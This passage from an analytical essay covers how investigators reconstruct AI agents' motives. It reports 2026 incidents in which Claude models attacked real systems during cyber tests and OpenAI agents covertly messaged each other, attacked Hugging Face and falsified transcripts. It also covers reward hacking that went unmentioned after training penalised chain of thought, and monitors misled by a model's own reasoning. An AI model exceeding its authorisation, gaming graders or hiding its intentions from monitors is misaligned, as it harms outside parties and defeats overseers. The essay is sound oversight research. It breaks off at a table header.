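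The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The written descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, and it chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. "xqc" was the default setting of another tool in the prompt, and when the researchers changed that default, Gemma stopped choosing the channel. But the descriptions of Gemma's activations mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity.

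This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to read a model's reasons directly, but similar tools have helped investigators find hidden habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The result also covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

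OpenAI has used a method that compares which internal features contribute to responses with and without a behaviour, then strengthens or weakens those features and generates new responses. This counterfactual test inside the model can provide causal evidence that reading the features alone can't. Only investigators with white-box access can use it.

### An automated investigator

Karvonen and colleagues also built a program that automates most of an investigation. For each prompt, it collects 30 responses from the model under study. A second model looks for surprising behaviour in them and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, changing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation.

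In one example, Gemma had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrongly treated `max` as the upper limit of the result. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, and adding a comment that explained what the inputs did still left the error rate at 73%. The agent concluded that the misleading names had influenced Gemma more than what the code did.

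An investigation costs about one to two dollars, excluding the cost of running the model under study. At that price, a company could investigate thousands of oddities before any of them caused an accident. But the program only examines behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of responses, so it would not examine a dangerous script that a model writes once in 50 attempts.

The individual experiments seem fairly reliable. When another agent repeated the changes from short descriptions, about 90% gave a consistent result. But Karvonen and colleagues think many of the written explanations are partly wrong or leave out important causes, so they score predictions only against the measured results.

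They also trained models to write explanations like these about their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak models predict the effect of changing a prompt, but made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. This is only indirect evidence about the program's own explanations, which came from experiments, but it suggests that an explanation written like a careful investigation can mislead a reader if nobody has run the experiments.

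### Finding the right question

Reconstructing what a model did is the strongest counterexample to some researchers' view that monitorable reasoning is enough for oversight, even if the text becomes harder for people to follow. Even if a monitor could use the reasoning to answer every yes-or-no question about a run correctly, an investigator would still have to think of the right question.

An investigator examining R1's concealment would probably have asked whether the model objected to weapons or misunderstood the form. The idea that it wanted to be consistent with an earlier instance of itself came from reading what it had written. A person deciding on a proposal has less need for such unexpected ideas, because they often know beforehand what would make them refuse, such as a deletion outside the mirror.

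Karvonen and colleagues doubt that generating hypotheses is the hard part. They took four published cases in which a tool for reading activations had revealed the cause of odd behaviour, described only the behaviour to older Claude models, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. They expect that a leading model could nearly always find an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses, which investigators would then have to test.

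Four cases are not many, and the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. The objection is still convincing for short conversations, where testing takes little computing, but it is much weaker for long agent runs. Testing 100 guesses with 30 reruns each takes 3,000 reruns. If the agent works for an hour each time, that is 3,000 hours of computing, and the disk must be restored before every run. Readable reasoning that narrows the 100 guesses to five would cut this to 150 hours.

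### Whether models have motives at all

Asking what motivated a model may wrongly assume that the model is consistent. One part of its computation could produce an action while another represents that action as wrong, and it may hold a belief at one point in a text but not at the next. In such cases, there might be no single answer to whether the model "knew" it was violating the user's wishes. Kimi K2 Thinking may be an example, since it reached opposite verdicts on its own cheating and on someone else's.

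Researchers in the field reply that by a motive they mean a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, so they don't need models to have motives in the human sense. Avoiding effort, for example, counts as a motive if it correctly predicts that the model will take fewer shortcuts when there is less work to do. This seems a good answer, because it means experiments can refute a claim about a motive.

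Some investigations will end without finding a motive. DeepSeek V3.2 also concealed tampering, but the effect of who had tampered depended on why they did it. Aditya and Gerson did not trust themselves to predict its behaviour for new combinations of tamperer and reason. Karvonen and colleagues discarded between a third and two thirds of their test items when building their main dataset, mostly because the explanation behind them was too vague.

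An investigator can still report under what conditions and how often the action occurs, which may be enough to fix the problem. If reruns showed that the September model wrote unsafe scripts whenever a folder contained junctions, Anthropic could fix that without determining what the model had known. To accuse the model of knowingly breaking a rule, an investigator needs more evidence, such as a finding that it behaves differently when it expects someone to check.

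## Two investigations of AI agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. Both cases led to long public reconstructions. Anthropic investigated its own models and could run them again to test its explanations. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents and had to work almost entirely from records.

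### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, a week after the company started searching its test records. Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

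Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers to selected partners, published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for it, and broke into someone else's system.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the test). In their reasoning, the models repeatedly described the real systems as part of the exercise, usually as a simulation, so the company concluded that they had held a false but arguably reasonable belief. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

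The same report contained facts that did not fit this explanation well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but carried on.

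By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named motivated reasoning and recklessness as preliminary findings. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July judgement. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

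The first explanation hardly hindered the urgent fixes. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests the day it began its search, before it had any explanation, and a properly sealed test environment would have prevented the incidents whatever the models believed. Anthropic also now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), which can turn out to be false. But if the company had kept its first explanation, it would have had much less reason to change how it trains its models.

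### Whether Mythos 5 believed in the simulation

Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5, so it tested whether the model could have recognised that it was on the real internet. It showed fresh instances of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1% as such signs. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

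The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which had read instructions saying there was no internet access, while the fresh instances hadn't. Suppose an output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A reader who starts at 50% should then think it 80% likely that the internet is real, but one who starts at 1% because of the instructions should only reach about 4%.

But evidence accumulates, so after five independent outputs of this kind, the second reader should reach 91%. The real outputs weren't fully independent, since an elaborate simulation might fake them all, but the model's doubts should still have grown as it went on.

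Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in nearly nine out of ten answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. This decline is better evidence of bias than the gap between 79% and 1%.

To test whether the professed belief affected what Mythos 5 did, Anthropic added signs of a real system to the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, then let it continue. The share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share with harmful actions stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those continuations it looked for a simulated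 way to publish it instead.

So the July explanation was partly right, because the model would have acted differently if it had been certain that the internet was real, but being unsure did not change what it did. Someone who will fire a gun unless they are certain it is loaded is reckless, even if they sincerely think it is probably empty.

The added signs of reality may have changed the model's wording more than its estimate of the chance that the target was real. When Anthropic asked at the end of such continuations whether real people or systems might suffer, 17% of the answers were yes with these signs and 10% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos 5 may still have assigned a very low probability to a real target. That would make its behaviour easier to understand but hardly acceptable, since even a 5% chance of attacking strangers should have been enough to stop it.

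Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often when the question described its answer as a private note, in 27% of answers compared with 13% of ordinary ones. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns from people, but calls the effect small. Describing the answer as private also suggests that there is something to confess, which alone could increase admissions.

When the model admitted some possibility of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed.

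Tools that read the model's activations gave weaker evidence. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, a written description of its activations indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so the case falls somewhere between a mistake and a knowing violation.

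### Similar attacks with different causes

The other two models had also attacked real systems, but the changes that stopped them were different.

| Model | What had little or no effect | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | A plain statement that the host was real |
| Research model | The name of a real company (it stopped in 5.5% of reruns) | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or permission to give up |
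| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | An operator's note that prohibited access |

In July, Anthropic had taken comfort from a single transcript in which the research model stopped after recognising a real company. That looked like good judgement, but later reruns suggested that stopping so soon was rare. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment of recognition, it stopped within ten actions only about once in 18 attempts. It might still have stopped later. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. But if whatever kept it going at first continued to do so, it might never have stopped.

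This model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before it reached the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic added an instruction saying the model could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every rerun, which suggests a simple fix. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a software fault kept it running.

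Opus 4.7 already knew that its target was real. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of answers, but when asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. When the company's system carried a notice prohibiting access, the share of reruns in which the model touched the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read data. An engineer who accepted the July explanation might have worked on making real systems easier to recognise, which would not have helped here.

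Reminders can also lose their effect. When Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the message came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. A supervisor who warns an agent once and then lets it run can't rely on the warning to keep working.

Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but it found a decision that it now regrets and that no transcript of the attack could have revealed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. Anthropic chose the version without them because employees found it more usable and it did only slightly worse on safety tests. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through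 training and gave it more of these exercises. This copy scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

### Why Anthropic still trusts what models say

Anthropic acknowledges familiar weaknesses in its methods, such as incomplete reasoning and answers that depend on the wording of the question. It adds that the tools that describe activations sometimes produce made-up descriptions, and that a model that starts partway through an attack may continue just because the earlier text was already harmful. Language models also graded most of the results, and nobody could check every grade by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

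Even so, the company trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This is surprising, because the company had just corrected an error caused by believing a model's reasoning. Researchers can learn from experience how such text tends to be wrong, but their experience doesn't make the text more truthful.

The assessment is more careful than this ranking suggests. Nearly all of its important findings come from comparing what the model said with other evidence, such as how a fresh instance read the same output or how the model behaved after a change. Anthropic also reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about how much weight to give a model's account of itself.

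### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether two of its safeguards would have caught the three attacks. The first was a language model monitor that reads transcripts afterward and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The second was the filter in Claude Code's auto mode, which judges actions before the agent takes them, without access to the agent's reasoning.

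| Model | Monitor that reads the reasoning | Filter that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the attack | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Research model | Would have caught the attack | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |

The monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the same monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A person deciding whether to approve those actions could easily have made the same mistake after reading the reasoning.

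But the reasoning shouldn't be removed everywhere. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it, because the actions looked like an ordinary exercise. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases, but would also cause more false alarms.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

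The OpenAI case was far larger. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

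OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

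The investigators first had to find out whether the records were complete. OpenAI had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could easily have missed agents on the edge of the attack. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts from the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts still had small gaps.

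The additional records allowed the investigators to correct some basic errors. They had thought a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of a phase of some large project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. If they had published after the planned two days, they would have misunderstood who was organising the work.

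No one could have read all this in the time available. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had been only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for the whole set. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote over a thousand pages and used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

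Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this was unreliable. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, often missed the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. About 5% of the attacking agents had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on other instances of itself. The investigators noticed no lies but doubt they would have detected any.

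The attacking agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. These changes appear to have been only small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. This is a good reason to keep a second record that agents can't access.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system for their test worked. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the system would check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't used such a check. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test.

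The evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 had shown an interest in the scoring system. But 89 had also shown an interest in solutions or in other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. When the analysis agent had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring system for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

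Unlike Mythos 5, these agents didn't excuse the attack as a simulation. In the sample the investigators checked, no agent had concluded that the attack was part of the task, and many wrote that it wasn't. One acknowledged this but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried.

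These agents probably knew they were breaking the rules, but the ranking of their motives is much less certain. A counterfactual test could have shown whether they would still have attacked after learning that nobody would check their methods. The investigators couldn't run this test on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because they had no access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

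### Who should investigate

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents at major companies acted against their users' intentions. METR also listed the access investigators need. Neither of the two investigations had both that access and independence.

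| What METR asks for | Outside researchers at OpenAI | Anthropic on its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Not the main one | Yes |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete, for a limited period | Yes |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Its own staff |
| Searching the training data | Outside the agreed scope | Yes |
| Retraining to test a suspected cause | Outside the agreed scope | One comparison |
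| Independence from the company | Yes, but the company could redact | No |

The OpenAI investigation had substantial limits. Wijk and colleagues answered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work, so the report doesn't establish whether this could happen again. The period they investigated ended on 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. Agents had also been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

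OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators' private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can't check this, and they can't judge from a paraphrase whether an agent's wording supports the motive the investigators inferred from it.

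Nobody paid METR for the work, but it depends on companies inviting it in, which could still affect its independence. The investigators write that they knew they might discourage future invitations. They admit that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An authority that can demand access, as the EU's AI Office can for some systems, wouldn't have this particular problem.

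A company that investigates itself has a more obvious conflict of interest. Operational failure was the more comfortable explanation for Anthropic, because a configuration is easier to fix than a model. The company deserves credit for replacing that explanation with a less comfortable one. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation, although they would need access to the model to repeat the experiments.

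Even the prospect of an outside review was useful. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its own search had missed, in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026, so Anthropic's revised explanation still lacked an independent check.

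METR has published other work on Anthropic under varying terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. More access can therefore mean that readers see less of the evidence, because more of it is secret.

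Two parties can also investigate the same incident and publish separately, as happened after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October, alongside the institute's own report. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they had recognised the test.

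Both parties had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic had built the model and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. But a reader of both reports can see that the cause of the improvement is disputed, which a single report might not have revealed.

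## How each kind of explanation can mislead

An explanation can mislead its reader because the system that wrote it made a mistake, because training favoured text that people approve of, or because the system set out to deceive. Suppose the September agent had asked for permission to run its deletion script and had described the script as "deletes the old test mirror". The developer would have read the same description whichever of the three was the cause. The model might have failed to take the links into account, which would have been an honest mistake. It might have considered the links but left them out because short, reassuring summaries had earned better ratings in training. Or it might have left them out to get the developer's approval.

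The difference affects where the errors are. Honest mistakes occur wherever the system is weak, including in places the reader checks. Text from a system trained for approval tends to go wrong where most readers don't look. A system that aims to deceive can put the error where this particular reader won't look.

Training for approval can produce misleading text without anyone intending it. Suppose people approve 60% of proposals when the explanation mentions a risk and 90% when it doesn't. The company keeps only the explanations of approved proposals and trains the next version of the model to imitate them. If a share *x* of explanations leave the risk out, the share in the next version is

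0.9*x* / (0.9*x* + 0.6(1 − *x*))

Starting from 10%, omissions pass 85% after ten rounds, whether or not the risk is real.

A misleading explanation of a proposal only has to convince one person once, because the action then goes ahead. A false account of an accident has to stay consistent with logs, reruns and other witnesses for as long as anyone keeps checking. Five independent checks, each with an even chance of exposing the false account, would all miss it only about 3% of the time. But checks aren't always independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified parts of some transcripts, and a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning adopted its mistaken view.

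### Winning one person's approval

Most experiments on misleading explanations study the explanations people use to decide on an AI's proposal. In these experiments, the intent to deceive comes from the researchers, who instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people to take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of these, 180 worked alone and got 70.2% of the questions right. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for winning them over. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

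| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Both effects were larger than those of the paid humans. With these effects, people would do better with Claude than alone only if it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time.

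Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the human persuaders wrote about 14. But the only feature of the text that clearly accounted for part of Claude's advantage was its use of words such as "completely" and "totally". Liu and colleagues are cautious about this finding because they counted words without looking at how Claude used them. If the finding is right, Claude persuaded people partly by expressing certainty, which takes no effort to write and gives the reader nothing to check.

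An explanation can have an effect even without a persuasive style. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Each person judged 20 cases with predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

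The groups were about equally accurate. People followed the prediction more often when they had an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The extreme style probably sounded suspicious, and people who saw it took longer to decide. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. About 31% of people with neutral explanations did better than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those with either persuasive style, though that difference could be due to chance.

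These explanations supported the model's own predictions, so a wrong prediction was closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. Telling models to write neutrally therefore wouldn't remove the danger, and it might even make wrong predictions more convincing if exaggeration puts readers on their guard.

Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. One possible reason is that a deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds best, even if the writer doesn't believe it.

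### How far feedback protects people

People who learn that an adviser has been wrong should trust it less. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether they do, using two-choice questions about science, logic and probability that people usually found hard. Participants first answered 30 questions alone and averaged 49%, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of them with an assistant, which argued for answers the researchers had chosen. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time in one group and the wrong answer every time in another. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

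In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so agreeing with the assistant meant giving up a right answer. The last two columns show how many people ended up agreeing with the assistant on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
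|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% in the first row is surprisingly high for participants who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row, but it includes responses to both true and false claims. The assistant was right about the fifth question for roughly half of them, and about 40% would have switched by chance because they had been so unsure. The 21% in the third row is a better measure of resistance to a false claim. Without feedback, the same false claims persuaded 48%.

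Feedback therefore protected people quite well from an assistant that was always wrong, but it made them easier to mislead when the assistant had previously been right. In the third experiment, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of people who had received feedback to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. With roughly 50 people in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense because feedback had given people a good reason to trust the assistant just before it misled them.

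The developer in September was in this position after ten successful repairs. A deceptive system could also deliberately build a good record before making its one harmful proposal.

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people learned after every case whether they had been right, yet explanations seemed to make them follow more wrong predictions. People can learn from feedback that a system is right about 70% of the time without learning which 30% to reject. Developers responding to approval prompts get even less feedback. They may never learn whether a command they rejected was safe, and the damage from one they accepted may not appear for weeks.

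Knowing the subject also helps people avoid being misled. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which people couldn't have used the assistant's record to tell whether it was right. Among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, models were about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues' participants, who knew most of the answers already, resisted false arguments better than true ones. A person approving commands they don't understand is more like the students who were guessing.

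People also trusted human advisers less from the start. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it about the first question, compared with 50% for human persuaders. Participants then gave GPT-5 more credit for a good record than they gave the humans.

The participants often noticed that an assistant was unreliable but couldn't tell why. After feedback on four wrong answers, they rated the chance that it had made errors at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. The cause hardly matters for a single decision, since they should reject the advice either way, but an investigator has to determine it.

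### How training can change the evidence

A company that trains a model on its reasoning can damage the record before any accident happens. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this unintentionally, because a penalty for reward hacking also applied to what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the code.

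Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

An investigator who only counted the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the later 126 went unmentioned, so unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, although most hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning.

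To see how a penalty can have this effect, suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if the grader notices a shortcut. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The grader notices 20% of shortcuts when it sees only the work. When it can also read the reasoning, it notices 90% of the shortcuts mentioned there. The table gives the average score for each kind of attempt.

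| | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader sees only the work |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Training makes a model more likely to do whatever scores well. When the grader reads the reasoning, a model scores best by taking a shortcut and not mentioning it. Shortcuts still raise the score when the grader sees only the work, but leaving them out of the reasoning doesn't help. Keeping the reasoning from the grader therefore doesn't stop the shortcuts, but it lets an engineer find them in the reasoning and repair the test.

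Google's run was small and wasn't part of any model it released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. In a similar run in the report, the reasoning was hidden from the grader, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, rather than continued training alone.

In 2025, *CoT Monitoring* found that a monitor with access to an OpenAI model's chain of thought caught reward hacking much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. This gives companies a strong incentive to use such a monitor to penalise every hack it finds, but they might then lose the evidence in the chain of thought that made the monitor effective.

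Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. The exposure may not have changed the models' reasoning, but investigators who read it can't rule that out. Anthropic trusts models' reasoning partly because researchers have experience interpreting it, and that experience is less useful if training has changed how the next model writes its reasoning.

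A model's ability to deceive in writing can also go unmeasured. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. This ability doesn't imply that the model has hidden anything, but it makes a chain of thought with no signs of a plan weaker evidence that there was no plan. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. This loss is most serious when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports that monitoring can fail in that situation.

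### Training the visible text separately

The same conflict can arise when a company wants to please the people who approve proposals. Suppose an approval prompt displays the model's reasoning, which includes "I haven't checked whether this folder contains links". Some users will refuse the command, and others will give the model a poor rating. If the company rewards the model for approval, later versions will write fewer sentences like this. The person deciding will then miss a warning, and an investigator won't have evidence that the model had considered links.

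A company could train the two kinds of text separately, rewarding the explanation that users see for being clear and pleasant and leaving the reasoning alone. Some products already separate the two. According to *Gemini thinking*, a Google guide for developers, the software returns only the final output by default, and a summary of the reasoning is optional.

Google's comparison run supports this reply, because the reasoning still mentioned hacks once the grader couldn't see it, even though training presumably still rewarded the solutions. But the run doesn't test whether rewarding pleasant explanations would change the reasoning. The same network writes both, so a habit it learns in one may carry over to the other. A model that has learned to leave doubts out of its explanations might also stop writing them in its reasoning.

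Summaries can also undo the separation. If users rate an answer after reading a summary of the reasoning, their ratings depend partly on what the reasoning contained. A model whose reasoning included fewer worrying sentences would produce more reassuring summaries and get better ratings, even though no grader read the reasoning itself. To avoid this, the company would have to collect ratings from people who hadn't seen the summary.

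A stricter separation would use a second model to write the explanation and apply the reward for approval only to that model. The reward would not shape the first model's reasoning. But the second model would still be trained to write explanations that win approval, and it might have little information about why the first model made the proposal.

So the reply seems right about the investigator's record, provided that nothing derived from the reasoning affects the reward. The accidents at Google and Anthropic show that a company can fail to keep the reasoning and the reward separate even when it intends to. Separating them also doesn't help the person deciding, who still gets an explanation that training has made as agreeable as possible. Companies could avoid part of that problem by rewarding explanations when people use them to make correct decisions, including correct refusals, instead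 of whenever people approve. To do this, a company needs cases where it knows the right decision, such as commands with planted dangers.

### Matching defences to the source of error

| Source of error | Before a decision | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
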